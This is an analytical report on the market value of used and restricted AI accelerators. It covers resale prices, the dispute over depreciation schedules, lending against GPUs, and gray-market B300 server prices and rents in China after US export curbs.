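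Resale prices also depend on the chip's physical form. A plug-in card fits many ordinary servers, while an SXM module needs a matching board. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) cites a forum seller asking $4,500 for a plug-in A100 with 40 GB in April 2025, and a commenter who had seen SXM versions for as little as $2,500 in August 2026. Among professional buyers, the SXM module is priced higher because it is faster and these buyers are more likely to have the boards. Compute Exchange's indicative range for the third quarter of 2026 is $22,000 to $27,000 for a used SXM H100 and $16,000 to $20,000 for the plug-in card.

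Companies mostly buy whole servers, so a price per chip has to leave out the other parts:

price per chip = (server price − value of other parts) ÷ number of chips

A used server with eight H100s cost $150,000 to $180,000 in early 2026, according to Philpot. Dividing the midpoint by eight gives about $20,600 per GPU, but this includes the value of the server's other parts. IntuitionLabs cites a breakdown of a new H100 server in which the GPUs cost $200,000 and everything else $50,000. If the other parts also make up a fifth of the used price, each GPU is worth $16,500. If they have kept their full $50,000 value, each GPU is worth $14,400.

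The second case is plausible because computer memory has become so expensive. PC Server and Parts, a reseller, warns that the memory for a new server can cost as much as a complete refurbished machine. A used server can therefore gain value while the accelerators in it lose value. Comparing used servers with new ones avoids having to guess, but the result describes the server rather than the chip. New H100 servers were priced at around $285,000, and used ones at about 58% of that.

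### Retained value by age

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) bought 128 used V100s, the generation before the A100, and ran language models on them for a year. They also collected the resale prices in the March 2026 rows below and the V100 price for May 2024. The last H100 row comes from CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs, and the rest come from IntuitionLabs.

| Chip | Date | Years since release | Resale price | Share of original price | Six-year straight line |
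|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, unused | December 2025 | 2.8 | $18,000 | 56% | 54% |
| H100 | March 2026 | 3.0 | $18,500 | 58% | 50% |
| H100 SXM | Third quarter of 2026 | 3.4 | $22,000–27,000 | 69–84% | 43% |
| H100 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 3.7 | $25,000–35,000 | 78–109% | 39% |
| A100 40GB, plug-in | April 2025 | 4.9 | $4,500 | 38% | 18% |
| A100 40GB | March 2026 | 5.8 | $1,900 | 16% | 3% |
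| A100 40GB | August 2026 | 6.3 | $2,000–4,000 | 17–33% | 0% |
| V100 16GB | May 2024 | 6.0 | $215 | 2% | 0% |
| V100 16GB | March 2026 | 7.8 | $60 | 0.6% | 0% |

The original prices are the launch prices of the V100 ($10,000) and A100 ($12,000) and the 2024 price of a new H100 (about $32,000). All three are approximate because NVIDIA publishes no list prices. The last column shows what each chip would be worth if it lost a sixth of its original price each year.

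Age alone is a poor guide to resale value. After about six years, the A100 had kept 16% of its launch price and the V100 only 2%. The H100 seems to have become more valuable as it aged, which is plausible given how much rents rose in 2026. But part of that increase probably comes from a change in sources, since the earlier prices are from a Reddit seller and a research team and the later ones are from businesses that serve GPU buyers.

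Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to their prices for each chip:

price after *t* months = launch price × exp(−(*t*/τ)^β)

For the A100, τ is 61.7 months and β is 4.66. A β above 1 means the chip loses value at an increasing rate. The curve fits the data almost perfectly, but it did not predict well. For August 2026, 75 months after launch, it gives about $1,000, while sellers were getting or asking $2,000 to $4,000. It also implies that an A100 still had 92% of its value after three years, an age for which the researchers had no data.

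Resale price ratios can also greatly exaggerate differences in usefulness. At resale prices of $18,500 for an H100 and $60 for a V100, one H100 cost as much as about 310 V100s. In tests by Cao and colleagues, an H100 generated text as fast as about 17 V100s with an 8-billion-parameter model, and about 200 with a 70-billion-parameter model. Running costs explain much of the gap between the price and speed ratios. A V100 draws up to 300 watts, and at that power, electricity for a year of continuous use costs about $260 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, over four times the price of the chip.

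The same effect appears whenever rent is close to running costs. Suppose one old chip rents for 80 cents an hour and another for $1.10, and both cost 60 cents an hour to run. The second chip earns about 1.4 times the rent but 2.5 times the profit (50 cents instead of 20), so its resale price should be about 2.5 times as high. Rents are therefore much better than resale prices for comparing the usefulness of old chips.

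### What never reaches the market

An owner who can rent out an H100 profitably has little reason to sell it, so the used chips for sale come disproportionately from owners who lack customers, power or working servers. Cao and colleagues found no bulk prices for the first three or four years after a chip's release, because the hyperscalers were still using it.

Lenders keep other chips off the market. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the credit agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale bar them from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. These restrictions can bias resale prices in either direction. If the few chips for sale are the ones their owners could not rent out, their prices understate what the installed fleet is worth. But if the companies that own most of the chips were free to sell, the extra supply could push prices well below today's.

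Most published prices are also only asking prices. IntuitionLabs could not retrieve eBay's record of completed sales and relied on forum posts and sellers' own estimates. In March 2026, people in one forum thread valued the 32 GB V100 at $600 to $1,200. For the 80 GB A100, Compute Exchange gives $7,000 to $9,500, Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets* gives $12,000 to $18,000, and Philpot found a listing at $18,900. Chinese prices don't belong in the comparison because a smuggling crackdown helped push used A100 servers there to as much as $82,000, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026).

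A low price may also come with a risk of failure. Cao and colleagues stress-tested their V100s, rejected the unsuitable ones and installed 10% more than they needed. If a buyer pays $2,000 each for untested chips, rejects one in ten and keeps another tenth of the required number as spares, each chip in service costs about $2,440. Resellers' warranties often cover only the first buyer. NVIDIA publishes no standard warranty period for these chips, so buyers have to check each unit.

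### What one price and one rent imply

Rearranging the earlier relation between rent and purchase price gives the loss of value a buyer must be expecting:

expected yearly loss ≈ (yearly rent − operating cost) ÷ price − interest rate

In March 2026, one-year H100 contracts cost about $2.35 an hour in SemiAnalysis' survey, or $20,600 a year. A used server cost about the same per chip, so a buyer could recover the whole price in a single year before costs. With operating costs of $4,000 a year and interest at 10%, the expected loss is

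($20,600 − $4,000) ÷ $20,600 − 0.10 ≈ 71% a year

The same figures can be expressed as a remaining life of *n* years, during which the rent stays constant and after which the chip is worthless:

price = (yearly rent − operating cost) × (1 − 1.1^−*n*) ÷ 0.1

This gives a remaining life of 1.4 years. The H100 had been on sale for three years, so buyers would be assuming a total life of about 4.4 years.

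How strongly that supports the pessimists depends on the buyer's costs, which vary a lot. Suppose the buyer also spends $5,400 per chip on networking and replacement parts, pays $6,000 a year in operating costs, and has customers for only 80% of the hours. The expected loss then falls to 30% a year, and the remaining life rises to three years, for a total life of six years. Both sets of costs are invented but reasonable. The same resale price and rent can therefore support either side of the argument unless the buyer's costs are known.

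A bad purchase price can do just as much damage. UOB's *Compute is revenue* (2026), a June note from the Singaporean bank, divides purchase prices by monthly rents and gets 8.8 months for the B200, 13.5 for the A100 and 19.4 for the H100. All else equal, a higher price-to-rent ratio means that buyers expect a chip to keep earning for longer. It would be odd for them to expect that of the H100 rather than the much newer B200. The likelier explanation is that UOB's H100 price is too high. At $37,500, it exceeds the bank's price for a B200. With the used price of $18,500 from March, the H100's ratio drops to 9.6 months. (UOB leaves out servers, power, financing and idle time, so none of these figures is a true payback period.)

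### When resale prices and rents disagree

If resale prices are low compared with rents, buyers may expect rents to fall. The prices of long rental contracts offer a way to check. Ornn's estimated five-year price for the H100 is 59.8% of its one-month price, or $1.96 an hour if the one-month price was close to Ornn's September rate of $3.28. After operating costs of $6,000 a year, and with interest at 10%, five years at that rent are worth about $42,000 today. Subtracting $7,500 for the rest of the server and the network leaves about $35,000 for the chip. Used SXM H100s sold for $22,000 to $27,000 that quarter, so even if buyers expected rents to fall as much as Ornn estimates, that would not fully explain the low resale prices.

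The buyer of a boxed H100 still needs power, cooling, a data center and a customer. When these are scarce, much of the rent goes to whoever has them, and the price of the chip stays low. Cape Fear Advisors points out that operators rarely move installed racks, so when a contract ends, the market sets a new price for an hour of computing rather than for the hardware. Buyers may also doubt that they could find a customer for five years.

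Scarce power is less likely to explain resale prices that are high compared with rents. High resale prices could mean that buyers expect rents to rise, or that posted rents are out of date. A new owner might also value guaranteed access to a chip more than the income from renting it out. But it makes sense to check for a stale or mislabeled price first.

### The dispute over useful life

When a company buys a server, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. Amazon used three years until 2020, and by the start of 2024 Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all moved to six. In 2025 Amazon went back to five years for some of its equipment, citing the pace of AI development. Meta instead lengthened its estimate to 5.5 years, which reduced its depreciation for the year by $2.9 billion.

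Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Michael Burry called stretched depreciation schedules "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" and estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Burry argues that NVIDIA's rapid releases limit a chip's economic life to two or three years. DSHR's Blog (2025) compares accelerators to Bitcoin mining machines, which had an estimated economic life of 16 months although miners depreciated them over five years. The comparison is imperfect because a mining machine does only one calculation and quickly becomes worthless when a more efficient machine is released, while an old GPU can still be used for smaller models or less urgent work.

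The cloud companies' defenders point out that old chips stay in service for years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google retired its last P100s after nine years and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. Physical wear does not seem to be what limits a chip's service life. A widely quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 and counts interrupted jobs, many of which needed only a restart. On a university cluster, technicians replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year, although the H100 figure appears to be based on only two cards.

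Rents have also held up. Philpot reports that when CoreWeave's H100 contracts expired, the company rented the chips out again at 95% of the original price. In Ornn's data, 2026 rents are 9% to 143% above what six-year straight-line depreciation implies.

The result of that comparison depends heavily on its date. In SemiAnalysis' survey, the midpoint for one-year H100 contracts fell from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, or 56% of its original level. Six-year straight-line depreciation would have left 57%. By March 2026, the shortage had pushed the rent back up to 77%, while the straight line had fallen to 50%. Rents above the line are good evidence that six years was not too long a depreciation period for chips bought in 2023, but weak evidence about chips bought at 2026 prices.

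Resale prices seem to favor the cloud companies at first. Every price in the table is higher than the six-year line implies, although the H100's margin in early 2026 is thin. If the buyer paid $40,000 for an H100, the top of the retail range, its March 2026 price was 46% of the purchase price, slightly below the line.

But the table measures age from the chip's release, while companies depreciate each chip from when they start using it. Someone who bought an A100 for about $10,000 in 2023 and sold it for $1,900 in March 2026 recovered 19% of the cost after about three years, when a six-year schedule would still value the chip at around half its cost. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), by the trader Standard Mobile Company, gives higher prices for both years, but they still imply that owners recovered only about 29%. The resale evidence therefore supports the critics mainly for chips bought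 late in a generation, which companies usually depreciate on the same schedule even though a successor will arrive sooner.

A six-year life can also be right while the book value halfway through is wrong. Suppose a chip earns $30,000 in its first year after operating costs, then $25,000, $18,000, $12,000, $9,000 and $6,000. It is useful for all six years, but after three it has only 27% of its earnings left, while the books still show 50% of its cost. Zeoli argues that accelerators do earn most of their money early, which no hyperscaler's depreciation schedule reflects. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, makes the related point that the fact that old chips still work does not prove that the accounting is right or the investment profitable.

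Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, finds the companies' estimates reasonable and blames the accounting rules instead. US rules do not require companies to depreciate the components of an asset separately, and a revised estimate affects only future years. If a company discovers in year four that its servers will last five years rather than six, it does not correct the profits it reported in the first three.

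### Residual value in lending

Lenders care what used accelerators are worth because they may have to sell or rent them out if a borrower defaults, but they try not to depend on that value. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) reports that lenders want a long contract with a creditworthy customer, or a guarantee from one, before they finance a cluster. They then check that the cluster's cash flow is at least 1.3 times the debt payments.

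For example, suppose a chip with its share of the server costs $50,000 and a six-year contract leaves $10,000 a year after operating costs. The debt payments can be at most $10,000 ÷ 1.3 = $7,692 a year. At 6% interest, those payments would repay a loan of about $37,800 without counting any resale value for the chip. That is 76% of the purchase price, within the usual range of 70% to 80%.

Interest rates support the same conclusion. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on a loan backed by Meta's commitment, less than one percentage point above Meta's own rate, while its unsecured bonds yield about 10%. Meta's promise to pay explains the low rate much better than the chips do. According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave's lenders also negotiated terms that depreciate the hardware in a straight line over six years, to a value of zero.

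NVIDIA would like lenders to value its chips more highly. Blake (2026) reports in *Nvidia AI Chips Pitched as Collateral in SpaceX Debt Deal* that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claims a productive life of seven to eight years, while most lenders assume four. With straight-line depreciation, a $40,000 machine is worth $10,000 (25%) after three years if it lasts four, and $25,000 (62.5%) if it lasts eight. The used H100's 58% in March 2026 is much closer to the eight-year figure. But Reuters reports in *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) that banks and investors still value the chips lower than NVIDIA does.

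Their caution is reasonable, because borrowers are most likely to default when rents are low, and many lenders could then be selling the same chips at once. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* compares such a glut to the market for used Teslas, which lost 25% to 30% of their value a year after Tesla cut the price of new cars. A resale price from the 2026 shortage is weak evidence of what a lender would get in a glut.

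NVIDIA has offered to take on some of this risk. It may guarantee residual value for up to 25% of a project, case by case, according to Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026). In a separate program, it promises neoclouds a minimum rent for six years in return for a share of any revenue above that level. In an illustrative example from Nishball and colleagues, the guaranteed rent averages $2.36 an hour, while a six-year contract for the same kind of chip costs about $4.00. The guarantee leaves the neocloud with little or no profit, but it covers the debt payments, so lenders can size the loan without forecasting the resale value. Much of the risk that rents collapse passes to NVIDIA.

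Some lenders could end up operating the hardware instead of selling it. Under a $5 billion loan from 2025, xAI's lenders can take over its Colossus cluster after a default and rent it out until they recover their money. McNulty (2026) argues in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* that the value of such a cluster depends on its condition and on the engineers who know how to run it, both of which are hard for lenders to assess. If those engineers leave, the lenders could be unable to earn the market rent on 200,000 working GPUs.

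## Reading gray-market and rental prices in China

In late November 2026, sellers in China were asking five to six times the US price for a server with eight B300s. The server does the same work in both countries, so barriers between the two markets must account for most of the difference. For example, a US lender that seizes a cluster of accelerators cannot legally sell it to some of the keenest buyers, because they are in China.

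The United States bars exports of NVIDIA's Blackwell and Rubin chips to China, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). The ban covers the B300 and the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*. Older US rules restrict the A100 and H100.

Washington allowed exports of the H200 in 2026 in return for 25% of sales, but Chinese customs had instructions to block it, James reports. By September, NVIDIA had sent small shipments of chips to China under tight conditions, according to Fadilpasic (2026) in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*. Beijing has also urged companies to avoid the H20, as Thubron notes in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. Banned chips that still reach China are sold on a gray market,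 where genuine goods trade outside the channels that the maker or the law permits.

### The price of a B300 server

In April 2026, a Reuters report carried by The Standard put the price of an eight-chip B300 server in China at about 7 million yuan, up from 4 million in late 2025. In June, the Financial Times found a price of more than 8 million. *倒卖B300* (2026), a report on the Shenzhen trade by the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), gives quotes for later months and two prices for servers that the seller would deliver weeks later.

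*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports a price of $2.8 million for early November. It calls the product a rack, but a full rack of 72 such chips would cost more than that even in the United States, so the price must be for a single server. By the turn of the month, quotes had reached $3 million according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), and up to $3.4 million according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

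| Date | Million yuan | Million dollars | Multiple of US price | Type of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 | 0.57 | 1.1 | Industry sources |
| April 2026 | 5.5–7 | 0.8–1.0 | 1.4–1.8 | Industry sources and quotes |
| June | over 8 | over 1.1 | over 2.1 | Traders' accounts |
| Early August | 9.1 | 1.35 | 2.5 | Quote, delivery in 8–12 weeks |
| September 8 | 10.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 | Contract, delivery in 4–8 weeks |
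| September | over 15 | over 2.2 | over 4.1 | Quotes for immediate delivery |
| October 10 | over 17 | over 2.5 | over 4.6 | Quotes for immediate delivery |
| Early November | 19 | 2.8 | 5.1 | Reported market price |
| Late November | 20–23 | 3.0–3.4 | 5.5–6.2 | Quotes |

The multiples use US prices of $500,000 for late 2025 and $550,000 after that. The Financial Times gives a US price of about $400,000, which would raise the June multiple to almost 2.9. The exchange rate is 7 yuan to the dollar until June and 6.7 afterwards, matching the rates Reuters and Caijing used. News reports convert the same yuan prices at different rates, so comparing Chinese prices in yuan is safer.

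None of these figures comes from a recorded sale. The best evidence is the September 8 contract, which a supplier showed to Caijing, and a lease that Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI developer, signed in August. According to 鉅亨網's *#B300 新聞*, which cites Bloomberg, documents filed with a Beijing regulator show that Moonshot rented 32 B300 servers valued at 350% more than in the United States. That works out to about $2.5 million, or 16.6 million yuan, per server. Sellers were quoting similar prices at the time, but the value in a lease filing is not necessarily what anyone paid.

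The quotes are much less reliable. One middleman whom Caijing followed spent two months looking for B300s without completing a deal. At a hotel where an owner of B300s was supposedly staying, he found 40 or 50 people waiting, all of them middlemen. If they all advertise the same server, the market looks far bigger than it is. When he did find a seller with a B300 in stock, the seller would sell it only if the buyer also ordered eight more for later delivery. The quoted price of one server doesn't reflect that commitment.

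The late-November reports also disagree about whether B300s were available. Ferreira describes them as easy to find, while a Shenzhen reseller quoted by 方 said they were sold out and buyers had to settle for H200s, H100s or A100s. A quote of 20 million yuan for a server that nobody can deliver has the same defect as a posted rental rate for a chip that is out of stock. The latest multiples could therefore be well off, although the price path up to June is fairly solid and the direction since then is hardly in doubt.

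### What the premium pays for

The late-2025 price gives a rough idea of what it costs to supply a banned server when servers are plentiful. A B300 server then cost about $570,000 in China and $500,000 in the United States, so the $70,000 difference covered the importers' costs, risks and profits. (The difference would be $170,000 with the Financial Times's lower US price.) By October the difference was about $2 million. Ordinary import costs can't have risen that much, so the increase must come mainly from scarcity and the greater risk of getting caught.

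Scarcity and the premium sellers charge for legal risk are difficult to separate because the same events cause both. Reuters' sources traced the scarcity to March, when US authorities prosecuted a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. A prosecution like this drives some suppliers out of the market, and those who remain charge more for the risk.

The risk of losing the goods, at least, can't explain much. If authorities confiscate a share *s* of all servers, the importer has to recover the cost of the lost ones from the rest:

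break-even price = US price ÷ (1 − *s*)

A server costs about 3.7 million yuan in the US. If authorities confiscated one server in five, the break-even price would be 4.6 million. They would have to confiscate 78% of all servers to explain a price of 17 million yuan. This calculation leaves out the risk of prison, because nobody knows how much money sellers would want for taking it.

The lack of warranty and support, by contrast, lowers gray-market prices. NVIDIA told Reuters that it provides no service for diverted systems. In the US resale market, testing and a limited warranty add 15 to 25% of the new price to what a seller can charge. The same share of the price of a new B300 server would be 0.6 to 0.9 million yuan. A B300 server with full support would therefore sell in China for more than the gray-market price, so the premium slightly understates the scarcity.

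The middlemen's fees seem to be small, and whoever owns the server when the price rises makes far more. The middleman in Caijing's account asked for the equivalent of 33,500 yuan per server, about 0.2% of the price, so a chain of five charging the same fee would add only about 1%.

Fraud and broken contracts can cost the buyer much more than the fees. Caijing describes a company that paid over 8 million yuan in advance for memory chips, only for an intermediary to disappear with all of it. If buyers lose one payment in ten this way, a server priced at 8 million yuan costs about 8.9 million on average.

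Broken contracts also explain why prices for later delivery are much lower. The September contract set a price of 10.3 million yuan, when servers in stock cost over 15 million. The penalty for selling the server to someone else was 30% of the contract price, or 3.1 million. A seller could therefore have refunded the customer, paid the penalty, sold the server for 15 million and still made about 1.6 million yuan more than by honoring the contract. A customer who signs such a contract gets a server if prices stay below about 13.4 million, but may well get only a refund and the penalty if they go higher. The 10.3 million yuan therefore bought something worth less than a guaranteed server. According to one of Caijing's sources, the B300s available for immediate delivery all came from broken contracts.

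The contract price included value-added tax, which the US prices do not. Caijing puts the rate on ordinary imports at 13%, so about 1.2 million yuan of the contract price would be tax.

Of the October price of 17 million yuan, roughly 3.7 million is the US price and up to 2 million is tax. Confiscation of one server in five would add about 0.9 million, and three middlemen about 0.1 million. That leaves about 10 million yuan for scarcity and the sellers' legal risk. The confiscation rate is invented, but doubling it would reduce the remainder by only about 1.5 million.

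Only the scarcity part reflects how useful the chip is, because buyers bid according to what they can do with it. The other parts would be about the same for a worse chip in a similar box, so they add similar amounts to both prices and bring the price ratio closer to one.

Even the part of the gray-market price that reflects scarcity depends on how many servers reach China as well as on what they can do. If half as many arrive next month, the price will rise even though the chip is no more useful. Dividing the Chinese price of a B300 by the US price of an H100 therefore doesn't show how many H100s a B300 is worth.

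### Buying against renting

Rents avoid several of these problems. A customer who rents a server does not lose it if the authorities seize it and can stop paying if it breaks down. Reuters reported in April that B300 servers in China rented for as much as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. With 730 hours in a month, this comes to

190,000 ÷ (8 × 730) ≈ 32.5 yuan, or about $4.65, per GPU-hour

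Dividing the purchase price of 7 million yuan by the monthly rent of 190,000 yuan gives a price-to-rent ratio of 37 months. Using Caijing's lower price of 5.5 million yuan for the same month gives 29 months. Both ratios would be higher at a typical rent, since 190,000 yuan was the top of the range.

The US rent for April has to be estimated. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) gives figures from Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for computing capacity. On its index, the B300 rose steadily from $4.55 an hour in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, which implies about $5.90 at the end of April. Ornn's B200 price supports this estimate. It was $4.95 in mid-April, and adding the 14% premium that the B300 later had over the B200 gives about $5.60.

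At $5.90 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server earns about $34,500 a month, so the US price of $550,000 equals about 16 months' rent. If one-year contracts cost 20% less than the index, it equals 20 months' rent. Even at the index's low of $4.55 and high of $7.72, the price equals 21 and 12 months' rent. Buyers in China therefore paid the equivalent of roughly twice as many months' rent for a server as buyers in the United States.

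Almost all of this gap comes from the purchase price. The Chinese server cost about $1 million instead of $550,000, but it rented for about the same as it would have on an American one-year contract. This is probably because a Chinese company could not legally bring a B300 into China but could rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. Chinese customers had little reason to pay a local provider more than the foreign rent plus a premium for avoiding the inconvenience of going abroad. This limited rents in China, but nothing comparable limited the price of the server.

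Foreign rents set a ceiling on Chinese rents but not a floor, because few American companies would rent banned chips in China even if rents there were lower. Chinese rents could therefore fall well below foreign ones and stay there. In 2024, a server with eight A100s cost $6 an hour in China and about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. The discount had disappeared by June 2026, when the Financial Times found that Chinese rents matched or exceeded American ones.

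The providers' costs may have mattered too. A provider that bought a B300 server for 4 million yuan in late 2025 could rent it out for 190,000 yuan a month and recover the price in 21 months, about as quickly as an American provider on one-year terms. It could afford to charge less than a provider that had to pay 7 million yuan for the server.

That leaves the question of why anyone would pay 7 million yuan. The relation between rent and purchase price from the resale market gives a clue. With operating costs of $6,000 per chip a year and interest at 10%, the Chinese figures imply an expected loss of value of only 18% a year:

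(2.28 million − 0.34 million) ÷ 7 million − 0.10 ≈ 18%

The same calculation for the United States, at one-year contract rates, gives about 41%. Buyers in China apparently expected their servers to hold their value because replacements would be hard to get. That expectation was too cautious, since by October the price had risen by 10 million yuan, more than four years of rent at the April rate.

Some buyers also had reasons to buy that rents would not reflect. A company that owns its servers does not need to worry that a foreign provider will cut it off. Fear of US sanctions encourages renting instead, since Reuters' sources said that many Chinese technology companies avoid having NVIDIA hardware on their books. Higher rental demand should make the ratio smaller, so fear of sanctions can't explain the gap.

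### What the remote-access rule did to rents

On November 16, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule against using foreign data centers to get around the chip ban, as Haslam (2026) reports in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. The rule took effect three days later. Data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil that supply significant computing power to Chinese customers now need a US license to buy advanced American chips, and they have 90 days to get one.

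The rule makes it possible to check whether foreign rents capped Chinese ones. If they did, closing the foreign route should have pushed customers back into China, raising rents there, and left foreign providers with spare chips, lowering rents elsewhere. A worldwide shortage or glut would instead move rents in both places in the same direction.

The two rents did move in opposite directions. B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10% between mid-November and early December, according to 方. In the United States, Liquid Compute's index fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, a drop of 7%. Taken together, these changes made Chinese rents about 18% more expensive relative to American ones:

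1.10 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 1.18

Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, told Bloomberg that providers in Asia that had been serving Chinese companies had excess capacity and were trying to sell it in the United States. He said some owners wanted to sell the chips themselves. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rule, while B300s in Shenzhen were selling at record prices.

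The 18% still overstates what can be credited to the rule. The American figure starts at the end of October, more than two weeks before the rule, so some of the fall may have come before it. New supply was also lowering US rents in November. NVIDIA had meanwhile started to pressure providers. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on November 7 that the company wanted foreign cloud providers to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China. The rise in China is better evidence than the fall in the United States, because it started when the rule did and ran against the trend elsewhere.

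However, a few weeks is too short to see the whole effect, because customers with one-year contracts don't pay a new rent until they renew, and foreign data centers have until February to get licenses. Some chip sellers are also going beyond the rule by refusing to supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The gap between the two rents may therefore keep growing.

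A better test would use daily rents for the same chip in China, Malaysia and the United States, starting several weeks before November 16. If the rule was the cause, rents should have fallen more in Malaysia than in the United States, since Malaysian providers lost customers directly. The test could also include a chip that Chinese companies seldom rented abroad, whose rent in China should have risen less than the B300's.

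Chinese and American rents were never interchangeable, but until November the foreign route limited how far Chinese rents could rise. Now a higher B300 rent in China could simply mean that the licenses have not been granted.

### Comparing chips within China

Price ratios between chips inside China are more promising, because the chips face many of the same barriers. James cites a single Financial Times report that gave prices for three kinds of NVIDIA hardware. An A100 server rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 in June 2026. An RTX PRO 6000 rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000. The table divides the server prices by eight, assuming that the A100 servers also have eight chips.

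| Hardware | Yuan per chip, around the start of 2026 | Yuan per chip, June 2026 | Worth in A100s, around the start of 2026 | Worth in A100s, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 13.3 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 50,000 | 130,000 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| A100 | 25,000 | 75,000 | 1 | 1 |

A B300 has 7.2 times the A100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Compared with the 80 GB A100, it has 3.9 times the bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory capacity, counting its full 288 GB. Its price was 13 to 20 times as high, well above any of these ratios. Part of the reason is that the B300 supports the FP4 format, in which it reaches 14 petaFLOP/s, 45 times the A100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Customers who generate text in FP4 would pay more than 7.2 times as much for a B300 as for an A100. Running costs also lower the purchase prices of old chips, as they do in the US resale market.

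The RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB of memory and about the same memory bandwidth as an A100. It sold for 1.7 to 2.0 times the A100's price, even though the A100 figure includes a share of the server and the RTX figure does not. Bandwidth alone evidently does not set prices in China either. Thubron attributes the card's popularity among startups to its large memory. The card also belongs to the same generation as the B300 and fits in an ordinary workstation, which would suit a startup that can't afford a server.

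The barriers do not cancel completely. A100s went on sale in 2020, two years before the US restrictions, so some of those in China probably arrived legally and carry little legal risk. An A100 in China cost 75,000 yuan, or about $11,000, including its share of the server. That was not much more than in the United States, where used 80 GB chips were going for $7,000 to $9,500. The B300 cost more than twice as much in China as in the United States, so its price ratio to the A100 includes extra scarcity and legal risk, and 13.3 is better read as an upper estimate of its relative usefulness.

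Over about half a year, the A100's price tripled while the B300's doubled, so the ratio of the B300's price to the A100's fell by a third. Buyers who could no longer find or afford a B300 probably turned to older chips. Rising memory prices may also have contributed, since an A100 server contains a lot of ordinary computer memory that is valuable by itself.

Huawei's Ascend chips would make a useful comparison because they are legal in China and come with support. The newest, the Ascend 950PR, went on sale in March, but James reports that output is limited and that its software is far behind NVIDIA's. The B300's price in China also suggests that Ascend chips are too scarce or can't do the same work, since otherwise hardly anyone would pay five times the US price for a B300 without a warranty. Large buyers may still be switching, since Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving their 2027 hardware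 budgets toward Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report cited by 方.

The price ratio between an Ascend and a gray-market B300 would reflect more than the difference in usefulness, though. A company might pay more for an Ascend than its speed justifies because owning one carries no risk of US sanctions, or because the Chinese government wants it to. Weak software would lower the Ascend's price.

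The H200 could provide a cleaner measurement. Some H200s now enter China legally, and others are sold on the gray market. Because the chips are the same, the price difference between them would show what buyers pay for a warranty and a clear legal position. Analysts would first have to subtract the effect of the US government's 25% share. If NVIDIA passed all of it on to customers, the legal price would be a third higher for that reason alone.

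### The H20 as a test

The H20 is the best chip for finding out whether Chinese buyers pay for arithmetic or for memory, because it has less than half the A100's peak speed but almost twice its memory bandwidth. The next table shows predicted June prices for an eight-chip H20 server, calculated by multiplying the prices of A100 and B300 servers by the ratio of each specification.

| If buyers pay only for | Prediction from the A100 price | Prediction from the B300 price |
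|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (16-bit) | 285,000 yuan | 526,000 yuan |
| Memory capacity | 720,000 yuan | 2.7 million yuan |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.2 million yuan | 4.0 million yuan |

The two columns differ because the B300 cost more than the A100 per unit of every specification. But with either chip as the reference, a June price well above 526,000 yuan would mean that buyers valued the H20 more than its peak speed predicts.

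The gray-market reports by Reuters, the Financial Times and Caijing give no price for the H20, so they cannot show whether its price follows peak speed or bandwidth. There is good reason to expect a high price. ChinaTalk found that an H20 generates up to 20% more text per second than an H100, which suggests that customers who run models would value it at far more than 15% of an H100. If an H20 server had sold for 1 million yuan in June, the price would have been 1.9 times the higher of the two predictions from peak speed and somewhat below the lower prediction from bandwidth. That would indicate that buyers were paying mostly for memory.

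The H20's legal position complicates even this test. When NVIDIA sells it with permission, it comes with support and little legal risk, which raises its price relative to a smuggled A100's. But it lacks the scarcity premium of a banned chip, and Beijing's advice against buying it reduces demand. A price between 285,000 and 526,000 yuan would therefore prove very little, and a price of 200,000 yuan might only show that companies were following the government's advice.

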